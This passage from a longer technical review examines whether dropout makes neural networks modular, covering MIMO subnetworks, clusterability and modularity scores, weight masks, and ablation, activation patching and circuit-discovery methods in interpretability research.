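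### Independent subnetworks inside one network

Havasi, Jenatton and colleagues (2020), in *Training independent subnetworks for robust prediction*, produced independent subnetworks without masks. In their method, MIMO ("multi-input multi-output"), a network receives several unrelated images at once during training, say three, and has three outputs, each of which must classify its own image. After training, the network receives three copies of one image and averages the three answers. Only the first and last layers need to change, which adds about 0.03% to the number of weights.

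The subnetworks separate because information about one image is useless for classifying another. To check that they separate, the researchers held one image fixed, varied the others and recorded which units' inputs changed. Almost every unit responded to only one of the images. The subnetworks also disagreed with each other as often as separately trained networks did. When a network had only one image as input but three outputs, the outputs were nearly identical.

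On CIFAR-100, MIMO with three subnetworks reached 82.0% accuracy, compared with 79.8% for an ordinary network and 82.7% for four separate networks. A dropout network scored 79.6%, but Havasi and colleagues ran it only once per image, so this figure says nothing about averaging over masks. (Zhang and colleagues reuse it as their Monte Carlo dropout result for the same wide network. Their results for the 18-layer network do average over masks.)

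MIMO's subnetworks are closer to independent models than dropout's, but like FractalNet's columns, each learns the whole task instead of specialising in part of it. They also share the network's limited capacity. As Havasi and colleagues added subnetworks, each became less accurate, and the ensemble performed best with two to four.

On ImageNet, a 50-layer residual network didn't have enough capacity for even two fully independent subnetworks. Giving both subnetworks the same image 60% of the time during training solved this by letting them share some features. Accuracy was then 77.5%, compared with 76.1% for the ordinary network. As the proportion of identical images approached 100%, the subnetworks' predictions became highly correlated and the benefit of averaging them disappeared.

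## Does dropout make a network more modular?

Two research teams have measured the modularity of networks trained with and without dropout, and both found that dropout increased it in fully connected networks. One team grouped units by the strength of the connections between them, and the other by how similarly they behave. A high score on either measure means that the groups are distinct, but not that each group performs an identifiable function, as a module should.

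### Clusters in the weights

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, treated a network as a graph. Each unit is a node, and each weight is a link whose strength is the size of the weight, whether positive or negative. A network is clusterable if its nodes divide into groups with strong links inside and weak links between them. This is a purely graph-based definition, because it takes no account of the units' activity or of the task. (The paper supersedes a 2020 version, *Neural networks are surprisingly modular*.)

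They scored each grouping by its normalised cut, or n-cut:

n-cut = Σ_i W(X_i) / vol(X_i)

W(X_i) is the total strength of the links leading out of group X_i. The group's volume, vol(X_i), is the sum of the strengths of all the links at each of its units, which counts links inside the group twice. If a group's internal links have a total strength of 3 and its outgoing links a total of 4, its volume is 10 and its term in the sum is 0.4. Each term is therefore the share of a group's volume that comes from links leading out of it, and a lower n-cut means a more clusterable network. The researchers used an algorithm to find 12 groups with a low n-cut, so dividing the n-cut by 12 gives the average share.

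An n-cut can be low just because a few weights are much stronger than the rest. To control for this, Filan and colleagues made 50 copies of each network, randomly shuffled the weights within every layer of each copy, and measured the copies' n-cuts. If the trained network has a lower n-cut than all its shuffled copies, the arrangement of its weights must contribute to the clusters.

They trained fully connected networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, using either dropout at p = 0.5 or no regularisation. The datasets were MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing pictures. They scored each network before and after further training with pruning, which removed 90% of the weights. The table gives averages over five runs.

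| Dataset and training | n-cut | n-cut of shuffled copies |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, no dropout | 10.02 | 10.17 |
| MNIST, dropout | 9.97 | 10.30 |
| MNIST, no dropout, pruned | 8.88 | 9.18 |
| MNIST, dropout, pruned | 8.35 | 9.25 |
| Fashion-MNIST, no dropout | 9.88 | 10.08 |
| Fashion-MNIST, dropout | 9.70 | 10.05 |
| Fashion-MNIST, no dropout, pruned | 8.69 | 9.03 |
| Fashion-MNIST, dropout, pruned | 8.11 | 9.13 |

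Each of these networks scored lower than all 50 of its shuffled copies. Dropout roughly doubled the gap between a network and its copies before pruning, and tripled it after pruning. The results were similar with 4, 7 or 10 groups, but not with 2.

The effect is consistent but modest. In the pruned MNIST network, about 70% of a typical group's link strength leads out of the group with dropout, compared with 74% without it. Before pruning, dropout hardly changed the MNIST network's score, and the gap between the network and its shuffled copies widened mainly because the copies scored higher.

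Results for convolutional networks were mixed. Each node here is a channel, which applies one filter across the whole image. In a small network with three convolutional layers, the n-cut on MNIST was 10.69 with or without dropout. After pruning, it was 10.27 with dropout and 10.46 without. The shuffled copies scored even lower, so neither network was more clusterable than expected from its weight sizes alone.

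In a larger VGG network trained on CIFAR-10, dropout had a strong effect on modularity, but only when combined with pruning. The pruned dropout network had an n-cut of 6.34, compared with 7.98 for its shuffled copies. Without pruning, the dropout network was less modular than the network trained without dropout, with an n-cut of 8.84 compared with 8.19. Filan and colleagues note that dropout is standard for such networks, but pruning is not.

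#### When dropout prevented learning

Filan and colleagues tested whether training always produces clusters by training networks on images of random pixels with random labels, which a network can classify only by memorising them. With 60,000 such images, the networks learned nothing and were no more clusterable than their shuffled copies, even after pruning.

With 3,000 images, all ten networks without dropout memorised the labels. Their average n-cut was 8.75, compared with 9.15 for their shuffled copies, and every network scored lower than all its copies. The dropout networks averaged 21% accuracy on the training images. Their average n-cut was 8.82, compared with 8.98 for their copies, and only six of the ten scored lower than all their copies. Dropout weakened the clusters when it prevented the network from learning. Filan and colleagues conclude that clusters are a by-product of learning,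 so dropout doesn't seem to create them directly.

They also tested whether clusters form because different regions of a network process different kinds of input. They mixed MNIST digits with pictures of vertical lines, labelled by the number of lines. If each kind of image had its own region, a network trained on the mixture should have been more clusterable than one trained on either kind alone. Instead, its n-cut after pruning was 7.96, between 7.36 for lines and 8.88 for digits. With dropout, the mixture's score was again between the other two.

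This is weak evidence against reading the clusters as specialists, because the line pictures are artificial and the dropout networks were only 30% accurate on new ones.

### Clusters of similar units

In *Clustering units in neural networks*, Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022) looked at what units do instead of how strongly they connect. They trained 270 small networks on MNIST, each with two hidden layers of 64 units, and kept the 249 that reached at least 80% accuracy. Some networks had dropout at rates from 0.05 to 0.7, while others had an L1 penalty on the absolute size of the weights or an L2 penalty on their squares.

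The researchers scored the similarity of every pair of units in a layer. One of their measures is the size of the covariance between two units' activity, or how strongly the two vary together across images. They then searched for the grouping with the highest modularity score, Q:

Q = Σ_c (e_c − a_c²)

The calculation of Q first divides each similarity by the total of all similarities, so that they add up to 1. Then e_c is the share between units within group c, and a_c is the sum of the rows for that group's units. The term a_c² is the share that would lie within the group if similarity were spread without regard to groups. Q is zero when all the units are in one group.

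Suppose that a layer has four units with these similarities:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.6 | – | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.2 | – | 0.6 |
| D | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | – |

The best grouping puts A with B and C with D. The entries add up to 4, and each pair contributes 1.2 of that, so e_c is 0.3. Each pair's rows add up to half the total, so a_c is 0.5. Q is therefore 2 × (0.3 − 0.25) = 0.1.

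Now suppose that B becomes an exact copy of A, and D of C, so that the similarity within each pair rises to 1. If nothing else changes, the total is 5.6, e_c is 2/5.6 = 0.357, and Q rises to 0.214. Q has more than doubled because the layer has become more redundant, although it still has only two groups and has gained no new functions.

Copying does not always raise Q. If all four units become identical, every similarity is 1, and the highest possible Q is zero, which a single group gives. A high Q therefore requires units that are similar within groups but different between groups.

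Dropout raised the modularity score Q, and by more than either weight penalty did, although Lange and colleagues had predicted that it would lower Q by spreading functions over many units. The effect was larger in the first hidden layer and for measures based on how units respond to the input. The number of groups hardly changed with dropout and was usually between two and six, much as in untrained networks.

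The researchers conclude that dropout turns the units within each group into near-copies of one another, and that this has little to do with modularity in the ordinary sense. This fits the theory, because the dropout objective favours spreading one job over several units. But a steady number of groups does not prove it, because Q also rises when groups become less similar to each other. In the example, keeping similarity within pairs at 0.6 and lowering similarity between pairs from 0.2 to 0.12 also gives a Q of 0.214. Comparing the average similarity within groups at different dropout rates would distinguish the two explanations.

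Lange and colleagues suggest that near-copies may also explain the more clusterable weights that Filan and colleagues found. This is plausible because copies have similar connections, so the algorithm has fewer distinct patterns to sort into groups. Shuffling the weights would destroy this similarity. Neither team tested this explanation.

#### Which units belong together?

The groups also depend on how researchers define similarity. Lange and colleagues used eight measures, four based on how units respond to the input and four based on how they affect the network's output or its error. The two kinds of measure often produced different groups. Units that respond alike may therefore affect the output in different ways, which makes it hard to regard them as a module, because a module's function has to connect an input to an output.

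Both teams sorted individual units, but a network's functions may not correspond to individual units. In the earlier linear example, dropout favoured two hidden units that each carried a mixture of two signals, which could be separated only by recombining the units' outputs. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) examines whether a transformation of this kind can reveal modular structure that is absent from the individual units. If it can, measures such as n-cut and Q will miss some modules, and dropout might make them miss more.

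### Starting from the function

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, worked in the opposite direction, choosing a function and looking for the weights that perform it. They trained a network on a whole task, froze its weights, and then learned a mask that switches individual weights on or off. They trained the mask on examples from only one part of the task, with a penalty for keeping unnecessary weights. The remaining subnetwork can do that part of the task without retraining.

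They used these masks to test for two properties of a modular network, specialisation and reuse. Specialisation here means using different weights for different functions, and reuse means using the same weights each time the network performs the same function.

In a test of specialisation, networks were trained to add or multiply two numbers from 0 to 99 and give the last two digits of the answer. An extra input specified the operation. In a fully connected network, the subnetwork for addition scored 100% on addition and 0% on multiplication. When the input specified multiplication, it still added the numbers.

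The researchers also inverted the masks to see what the network could do without each subnetwork. Removing the addition weights left multiplication at 69% and addition at 13%. Removing the multiplication weights left multiplication at 17% and addition at 20%. Addition therefore depended heavily on weights that multiplication also used, so the two functions were only partly separate. In an LSTM, an older design that processes its input in steps, removing either subnetwork left both operations at 6% or below.

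To test whether networks reuse weights, Csordás and colleagues trained them to compute two separate sums, a + b and c + d. The networks learned addition twice, although one set of addition weights could have computed both sums. Removing the weights for a + b from the fully connected network left accuracy at 20% on that sum and 94% on c + d. The duplication provides no useful redundancy, because each set of weights works for only one pair of inputs.

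The masks may not find every subnetwork that can perform a task. In another test, Csordás and colleagues removed the weights for one sum from the hidden layers only, and accuracy on that sum was still around 90%. They suggest that the hidden layers contain several subnetworks that can each solve the problem, but they could not explain why this showed up only when the input and output layers were intact.

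#### Evidence that dropout increases specialisation

The same paper contains the best evidence that dropout makes parts of a network more specialised. Csordás and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, with dropout in its last two convolutional layers. They then learned a mask using images from only nine of the classes, so the mask could remove any weights that only the tenth class needed. They did not mask the output layer, so the removed weights came from the layers that detect features.

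In the network trained with dropout, accuracy on the missing class fell by 40 to 60%, while accuracy on the other classes hardly changed. The researchers report that the falls were roughly 30 to 40% larger than in a network trained without dropout, and conclude that the dropout network relied more on class-specific modules.

Redundancy can't easily hide the result of this test, because the mask can remove every copy of a detector needed only for recognising aeroplanes. This finding is compatible with Lange and colleagues' result, because dropout could produce groups of near-copies, with each group serving a different class.

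This evidence is still limited because the comparison covers only one small architecture. Some of the fall in accuracy may also come from how the researchers trained the mask. The training images included no aeroplanes, so a mask that makes the network call an aeroplane a bird incurs no penalty. Dropout also isn't necessary for such specialisation. In a 110-layer residual network, whose training recipe does not mention dropout, accuracy on the missing class fell by almost 100%.

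#### Structure without separate functions

Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, tested whether separate structure leads to separate functions. They built networks from two densely connected halves with only sparse links between them, and gave them a task that required the halves to communicate. They measured specialisation using weight masks, retraining and correlations.

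By all three measures, broadly, the halves specialised only when the links between them were extremely sparse. With even a moderate number of links, the functions of the two halves became entangled. The groups that Filan and colleagues found are not isolated, because even in the pruned dropout networks most of a typical group's link strength leads out of it. The two studies measure separation differently, but Béna and Goodman's result makes it risky to infer separate functions from a somewhat lower n-cut.

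### Does regularisation work by making networks modular?

According to a common informal argument, regularisation improves performance on new data by making networks modular. Dropout makes every part unreliable, so the network needs spare parts. Parts that can replace each other form a modular system, and modular systems adapt more easily to new problems. Weight penalties supposedly have the same effect because they discourage unnecessary connections between groups of units.

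The claim about spare parts is reasonable, but redundancy does not imply modularity. None of the 1,001 voters in the first section had a separate job. Four identical units do not form distinct groups either, and their Q is zero.

The evidence on weight penalties is also inconsistent. Lange and colleagues found that L1 and L2 penalties raised Q modestly. But in Filan and colleagues' pruned MNIST networks, training with an L1 penalty gave an n-cut of 10.06, compared with 2.72 for the shuffled copies (a lower n-cut means a more clusterable network). The weights were so uneven that almost any random arrangement would have been more clusterable than the trained one. Pruning, which removes connections altogether, lowered the n-cut in fully connected networks but didn't make the small convolutional network more clusterable than its shuffled copies.

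The final step links modularity to better performance on new data, but Filan and colleagues' results for dropout networks don't support it. On Fashion-MNIST, the networks trained with dropout were more clusterable than those trained without it but less accurate on new images, at 87.2% against 89.1% before pruning and 86.7% against 89.4% after. On MNIST, both had 98.0% accuracy before pruning, and the dropout networks were half a percentage point less accurate after it. Modularity may still help on other tasks, especially those where a network has to recombine familiar functions, but these results give no reason to think that dropout works by making networks more modular.

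### Training for specialisation

Ordinary dropout chooses its masks independently of the input, so the masks don't push any unit to specialise in one kind of input. Other training methods do encourage specialisation, through the task, the weights or the choice of which parts of the network learn from which examples.

#### Tasks with separable parts

Filan and colleagues designed tasks that a network could solve by processing each half of an image separately and then combining the results. They squeezed two MNIST digits side by side into one image, and the network had to output the last digit of their sum. For comparison, they used images with the same digit in both halves, where the correct output was that digit.

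After pruning, the networks that learned sums had an n-cut of 8.46, against 9.18 for their shuffled copies. With matching digits, the scores were 8.92 and 9.04. The separable task widened the gap from about 0.1 to 0.7, similar to the effect of dropout on ordinary MNIST images. With clothing pictures, the gap widened much less, from 0.35 for matching pairs to 0.41 for sums. The scores also don't measure whether the clusters correspond to the two halves of the image.

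Filan and colleagues also trained a network to calculate 512 polynomials from two input numbers. They left out dropout because it seemed to harm performance. The polynomials were all sums of the same few terms, so the network could calculate each term once and reuse the result. After pruning, its n-cut was 8.01, against 9.30 for the shuffled copies, a bigger difference than in any of the fully connected dropout networks.

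#### Encouraging clusters directly

Filan and colleagues also added a penalty to the loss to push the weights into clusters. In small networks trained on shrunken MNIST images, the penalty lowered the n-cut after pruning from 7.11 to 5.51, but accuracy on new images fell from 93.4% to 89.6%. Without pruning, accuracy did not fall, but the penalised networks were on average less clusterable than their shuffled copies.

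A simpler method changed only the starting weights. The researchers randomly gave each hidden unit one of ten tags, strengthened the links between units with the same tag and weakened the others. After training and pruning, the n-cut on MNIST was 5.75, compared with 8.35 for dropout, and accuracy was almost unchanged at 98.3%. The method had much less effect in convolutional networks.

Because the tags were random, the groups had no function when training began. Training may have given them one, but the low n-cut isn't evidence that it did. A network can keep clusters that reflect its starting weights rather than how it divides up the task.

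More recent work confirms that clusters need not specialise. Rossigneux and Haroun (2026) report in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* that a clusterability penalty developed by Golechha and colleagues (2025) produced clusters in fully connected layers, but these did not reliably become more specialised than groups in ordinary networks. Rossigneux and Haroun also tested a penalty of this kind. It reduced accuracy by about one percentage point on ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, and did not measurably reduce it on CIFAR-100.

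#### Choosing which parts learn from which examples

Gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses masks as dropout does, but its masks depend on the data. According to Rossigneux and Haroun, the masks control which parts of the network each example can update. Engineers specify them in advance to place a particular ability in a particular part. The method therefore trains parts differently, whereas dropout trains them all the same way on average.

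Other methods reward specialisation or the structure that might support it. *DNN Modularization via Activation-Driven Training* (2024) adds losses that encourage similar activity for images of the same class, different activity for different classes, and as few active units per class as possible. These losses tie specialisation to the class labels. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) penalises longer connections more heavily in networks that learn by trial and error. It then checks whether the clusters that form have functions, rather than assuming they do.

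Rossigneux and Haroun make groups of units compete instead of assigning each group a role in advance. They divide a layer into groups, typically four, and for each image keep only the group with the strongest activity, setting the output of the others to zero. An extra loss, which does not use the class labels, encourages a clear winner on every image and roughly equal use of the groups across many images. The method is like dropout applied to whole groups of units, except that the network's response to the image determines which group stays on.

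One measure is how much the winning group reveals about an image's class, scored from 0 to about 1.39 when there are four groups. On ImageNet-100, the score was 0.65 with competition, 0.05 with the clusterability penalty and 0.04 in an ordinary network. Accuracy was 57.8% with competition and 58.8% in the ordinary network. Classes from the same broad category, such as dogs or vehicles, shared a group about three times as often as expected by chance. With 16 groups, the specialisation was finer and accuracy fell to 56.8%.

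These scores show that the groups respond to different classes, but not that accuracy on those classes depends on the groups. To test for that dependence, Rossigneux and Haroun assigned each class to the group most active for it, then removed one group at a time and compared the drop in accuracy on that group's classes with the drop on all other classes. The table gives these drops in percentage points for two of the network's layers.

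| Layer and training | Own classes | Other classes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second layer, ordinary | 32.22 | 21.64 | 10.58 |
| Second layer, clusterability penalty | 37.40 | 15.50 | 21.90 |
| Second layer, competition | 22.38 | 11.39 | 10.99 |
| Third layer, ordinary | 19.90 | 13.13 | 6.77 |
| Third layer, clusterability penalty | 24.48 | 10.59 | 13.89 |
| Third layer, competition | 27.32 | 9.17 | 18.15 |

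In the second layer, competition hardly increased the difference, even though it made the winning group far more informative about the class. The groups in the ordinary network were arbitrary blocks of units, yet removing one still harmed its own classes about 11 points more than the others, so a difference of this size is not evidence that training produced specialists. The third layer provides better evidence, because competition nearly tripled the difference there. The clusterability penalty also increased the difference in both layers, but most classes then belonged to only one or two of the four groups.

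Rossigneux and Haroun also trained a version with the same extra loss but with every group on during training, then tested it with only the winning group active. The groups still corresponded to different classes, but they did not work reliably without the others. The researchers call them co-adapted specialists. FractalNet's columns, by contrast, worked alone, but there was no evidence that they specialised.

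Networks trained with one group at a time became less accurate when the researchers switched all the groups back on after training. Accuracy fell from 58.1% to 53.5% in a network with competing groups in its second layer, and from 59.4% to 36.2% in a network with competing groups in both its second and third layers.

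## What can ablation show about a network trained with dropout?

Rossigneux and Haroun tested for specialisation by removing groups of units and recording which classes lost accuracy. The result of such a test depends on what values replace the removed units' activations and on which other units remain active. Dropout complicates both because it sets many activations to zero during training and encourages units to duplicate each other's work.

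### What replaces a removed part

Researchers who ablate part of a network have to choose a replacement for its output, because the next layer still requires an input. Zero ablation replaces the output with zero, mean ablation with its average over a set of inputs, and resample ablation with its value on another input chosen at random.

The result can depend on whether ablation sets a unit to zero or to its mean. Suppose a unit outputs 10 on every input and the next layer subtracts 10 from what it receives. The unit carries no information, yet setting it to zero shifts the next layer's result by 10, while mean ablation changes nothing. Mean ablation can also mislead, however. If a unit outputs 0 on half the inputs and 2 on the rest, mean ablation sets it to 1, a value the next layer never received in training.

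*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of damage from ablating part of a network. Deletion is the loss of information that the part carried about the input. Spoofing is the harm done by the replacement value, which can make the network treat the input as a different one or put later layers into states that never arose in training. To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson propose optimal ablation, which replaces the part's output with whichever constant gives the lowest loss on the task. In practice, they start from the mean output and adjust it by gradient descent. Zero and the best constant both remove all the information the part carried about the input, so if zero ablation does more harm, the excess comes from spoofing.

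They compared the methods on GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI. The task, called indirect object identification, is to continue "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with "John". They removed single attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and single blocks of ordinary units. Most of the damage from the usual methods on this task was spoofing, since optimal ablation of the median component caused 11.1% of the loss from zero ablation, 17.7% of the loss from resampling and 33.0% of the loss from mean ablation.

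Which replacement value does the least damage depends on the network. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) argues that zeroing even an irrelevant component of a Transformer can push the running total of outputs outside its usual range, so zero does more damage than the mean. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, found that zero did significantly less damage than the mean in convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. A likely reason is that the ReLU units in these networks often output zero anyway.

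### Patching one run into another

In activation patching, researchers run the network on a clean prompt and on a corrupted one, such as the same sentence with other names, and store every component's output. They then repeat one of the runs, replace one component's output with its stored value from the other run, and measure how much the answer changes.

Patching can go in either direction. Noising replaces a component's value in the clean run with its value from the corrupted run, to test whether the correct answer depends on that component. Denoising does the reverse, to test whether the component's clean value is enough to restore the answer.

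The two prompts share most of their words, so the replacement is usually realistic. But patching only tests what differs between them, so a component that does the same thing on both prompts will look irrelevant, even if the network can't work without it. Li and Janson add that someone has to invent suitable pairs of prompts for each task, which may be impossible for more general behaviour.

### Either part or both parts

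Suppose a network's performance ranges from 0 to 1 and depends on two parts, A and B. The table compares three arrangements: either part is enough, both are necessary, or each contributes half.

| | Either is enough | Both are necessary | Each adds half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance with both | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Performance without A | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Performance without B | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Performance without both | 0 | 0 | 0 |
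| Sum of the two single losses | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Loss from removing both | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When either of two parts, A or B, is enough for the network to work, removing one at a time suggests that neither matters, although the network fails completely when both are removed. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) compares this case with one where both parts are necessary. Noising one part at a time finds A and B if both are necessary, but misses them if either is enough. Denoising one part at a time does the opposite, because restoring A alone is sufficient only when B isn't also necessary.

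Both tests can miss the groups that dropout produces. If the 1,001 voters from the first section reach a comfortable majority, removing one of them doesn't change the decision. Correcting one vote doesn't change it either if the corrupted prompt has produced a comfortable majority for the wrong answer.

Removing two parts together shows how they interact. In the table, the loss from removing both is larger than the sum of the losses from removing each alone if the parts can replace each other, smaller if they depend on each other, and equal if their effects add up. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) found units that could replace each other in a small digit classifier. For one pair, removing both units caused errors on more than half the images of one digit that the network still classified correctly when either unit was removed alone.

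But pairs are numerous, with 319,600 of them in a layer of 800 units, and a third copy defeats the test, because removing any two copies leaves one working. The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, avoids this by considering every possible combination of parts. For part i in a network of n parts, it is

φ_i = (1/n) Σ_S [V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S)] / C(n − 1, |S|)

S ranges over the sets that leave out part i, |S| is the number of parts in the set, and V(S) is the network's performance with only those parts active. C(n − 1, |S|) is the number of such sets of that size. The formula averages how much the network's performance improves when part i is switched on, over every possible order of switching the parts on one at a time.

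If either unit A or unit B is enough to produce the result, A adds 1 when it is added first and 0 when it is added second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.5. *Neuron Shapley* (2020), which applies Shapley values to neural networks, notes that a unit that never changes the result gets a value of zero and that two units with identical effects get equal values. Duplicates therefore share the credit, whereas ablating one unit at a time gives them none.

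However, A and B each have a Shapley value of 0.5 in all three columns of the table. The value shows that a part matters, but not whether it duplicates another part or depends on it. Distinguishing these two cases still requires comparing single and joint removals.

The Shapley value of part i is also the average effect of switching it on under random dropout masks whose keep probability is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. With a fixed keep probability, the average can be very different. If any one of ten copies is enough, a given copy matters only when the other nine are off. This happens on 0.2% of masks at a keep probability of 0.5, whereas the copy's Shapley value is 0.1.

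### From single parts to circuits

A circuit is a subnetwork proposed as an explanation of how a model performs one task. According to *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025), circuits generally contain no more than 5% of the model. Researchers usually search for circuits by treating the model as a graph whose nodes are components and whose edges carry one component's output to another. Ablating an edge changes the receiving component's input but leaves the sender's other connections intact.

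One way to search is to ablate each edge in turn and leave it ablated if the output hardly changes. Another is to learn a mask over all the edges at once, as Csordás and colleagues did with individual weights.

When two edges duplicate each other, the result of an edge-by-edge circuit search depends on the order in which it tests them. Suppose either A or B is enough. If the search tests A first, ablating A changes nothing, so the search removes it. B is then essential and stays in the circuit. Testing B first would leave A instead. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) attributes circuits that vary between runs and omit important mechanisms to such either-or arrangements, and proposes combining noising with denoising to fix this.

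*Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) proposed a circuit for the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small and set out three criteria. F(M) is the performance of the whole model M, and F(C) is the performance of circuit C with everything outside it ablated. The symbol \ means "without".

- **Faithfulness** requires |F(M) − F(C)| to be small.
- **Completeness** requires |F(M \ K) − F(C \ K)| to be small for every set K of parts of the circuit. The circuit should respond to damage as the whole model does.
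- **Minimality** requires every part v of the circuit to matter in some situation. There has to be a set K of other parts such that removing v as well as K from the circuit changes its performance a lot.

That paper measured performance as the model's score for the correct name minus its score for the other name. The whole model's figure was 3.56, and the circuit's differed from it by 0.46, or 13%. The paper introduced the two stricter criteria because other attention heads took over when the main ones were removed, so a faithful circuit could still be missing parts.

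In the two-part example, if either part is enough, A alone is a faithful circuit. But it isn't complete, because removing A reduces the circuit's performance to 0, while the whole model still has B and keeps a performance of 1. The circuit containing both parts is complete. It is also minimal, even though either part looks unnecessary while the other is present, because removing A matters once B has been removed.

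Completeness is hard to test fully because a circuit of 30 parts has about a billion subsets, so researchers try only some of them. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025), for instance, removed all the heads of one type at a time.

### Is there only one circuit?

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) defines non-uniqueness as the existence of two different faithful circuits, meaning circuits that match the model's performance within a chosen tolerance. Non-uniqueness is strong if the two circuits also share few edges. In the either-or example, A alone and B alone are both faithful and share nothing.

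This happens in trained networks too. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reviews a study that examined every possible explanation of small networks trained on logical functions and found several error-free circuits in the same network. It also cites evidence that the language model Llama 2 7B has parallel pathways that produce the same answer.

The circuit also depends on the examples used to find it. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), a circuit found on an even mixture of two tasks was faithful to both, whereas circuits found on only one of the tasks were not faithful to both. A circuit that is faithful to one task may therefore also serve other tasks, unlike a specialised module.

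A circuit may also have to be large. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) looked for the heads that let a model learn labels from examples in its prompt. A set of 79 heads preserved about 60% of the model's margin in favour of the correct label. A random set of about the same size from the same layers did hardly better than keeping no heads, so the choice of heads mattered. A larger set of 189 heads did better than the intact model. The researchers acknowledge that their account does not meet the minimality standard of a sparse circuit.

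Finding a faithful circuit is evidence that one subnetwork can do the task under a particular kind of ablation, but much weaker evidence that the network has a single module for that task. Since dropout favours duplication, it could well increase the number of faithful circuits. Counting them in matched networks trained with and without dropout would test this.

### Random masks as a test

Most circuit searches test one mask that removes everything outside the circuit at once. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) uses many random masks instead. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces, each responding to one pattern in the input and adding one pattern to the output. For every input, a small additional network predicts how important each piece is, from 0 to 1.

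The method then multiplies each piece by a random number between its importance g and 1. A piece with g = 1 stays whole, while one with g = 0 may be removed completely, partly or not at all. Training adjusts the pieces and the importance predictions so that the network gives its original output under these random multipliers, and a penalty keeps the importances low. A piece can therefore have low importance only if the output stays the same when it is removed in many combinations with others. The researchers tested the method on small artificial networks with known mechanisms, and it recovered those mechanisms with only small errors.

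Random masks expose a dependence that removing several parts of a network together can hide. Suppose one part adds 5 to the output and another subtracts 5. A single mask that removes both leaves the output unchanged, which would suggest that neither matters. Random masks will sometimes remove only one of them, and removing either one alone shifts the output by 5, so both matter.

The method handles duplicates less completely, because it can detect that the network needs at least one of two copies but still leave a working copy off the resulting list. If pieces A and B are each enough, the random masks fail when both have an importance of 0 but succeed when A has 1 and B has 0. The penalty favours that solution over giving both pieces 1.

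Random sampling can also miss rare combinations that do a lot of damage. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) therefore trained a later version of the method on both random masks and masks chosen to do as much damage as possible. They applied it to a language model with 67 million weights. The model used about 10,000 pieces overall but needed an average of only 205 at each position in a text.

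Under random masks, the loss on new text was 2.84, compared with 2.71 for the original model. The researchers then searched for the worst masks, still removing only pieces that the method had classified as unimportant. They measured the damage by KL divergence, which is zero when two models make identical predictions. It was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 40.2 after 320. Some combinations of these pieces were therefore far from dispensable, even though removing pieces at random did little damage.

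Bushnaq and colleagues don't think complete resistance to such searches is necessary, or even desirable. A thorough search can add up tiny effects from many inactive pieces, so requiring complete resistance would rule out some reasonable explanations. They suggest requiring resistance only to the removals that researchers are likely to make. A dropout network raises the same issue because it has trained only under random masks.

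### Removing more units than training did

Morcos and colleagues tested how much ablation dropout protects a network against. They trained networks with two hidden layers of 2,048 units on MNIST, with drop probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Some networks learned the true labels, while others memorised randomly shuffled ones. They then set more and more units to zero in random order and recorded accuracy on the training images, since no network can predict shuffled labels for new images.

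All the networks lost little accuracy until the fraction of units removed reached the fraction dropped in training. Beyond that point, the networks trained on shuffled labels failed much sooner than those trained on true labels. Among the networks trained on true labels, the dropout fraction made little difference to how many lost units they tolerated.

Morcos and colleagues had predicted a limit of this kind. A network that memorises can withstand dropout by copying information to several units, but training encourages only as many copies as are needed for the fraction of units dropped during training. For example, if a network has four copies and each is missing with probability 0.3, all four are missing 0.8% of the time. A fifth copy would lower this only slightly, to 0.2%.

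With half the units removed, all four copies are missing 6% of the time, but an answer may rely on many such groups. If it needs 20 of them, the chance that every group has a surviving copy is 85% at the training fraction of 0.3 and 28% at 0.5. A modest number of copies can therefore give good protection at the training fraction and fail when ablation removes somewhat more units.

The experiment doesn't show that the networks contained such copies, because the researchers didn't look for them. Their description of the method also doesn't mention rescaling the remaining units, so some of the damage could come from a weaker signal. They didn't include a network trained without dropout in the comparison. The paper tests such networks on MNIST elsewhere, but their layers had only 512 units.

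The results for true labels suggest that most of the tolerance beyond the training fraction came from the data. Morcos and colleagues argue that a network that finds real structure uses less of its capacity than one that memorises, so a random removal is less likely to hit something important. They also trained 200 networks with the same layout on CIFAR-10, varying only the random starting weights, data order and learning rate. Consistent with this argument, the five that did best on new images tolerated more removal than the five that did worst.

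Pan, Aggarwal and Pixley (2026), in *Pruning-induced phases in fully-connected neural networks*, varied the drop rate separately in training and testing. They used smaller networks, with two to five hidden layers of 50 to 200 units, and rescaled the surviving outputs at both stages. They averaged their results over 20 training runs, each tested under 100 random masks.

More training data lowered the loss on new MNIST images when the test drop rate was low, but raised it when the rate was high. The table gives the drop rate at which the effect reverses, with margins of error of 0.02 to 0.04.

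| Drop rate in training | Test drop rate at which more data stops helping |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 0.73 |
| 0.3 | 0.77 |
| 0.4 | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 |

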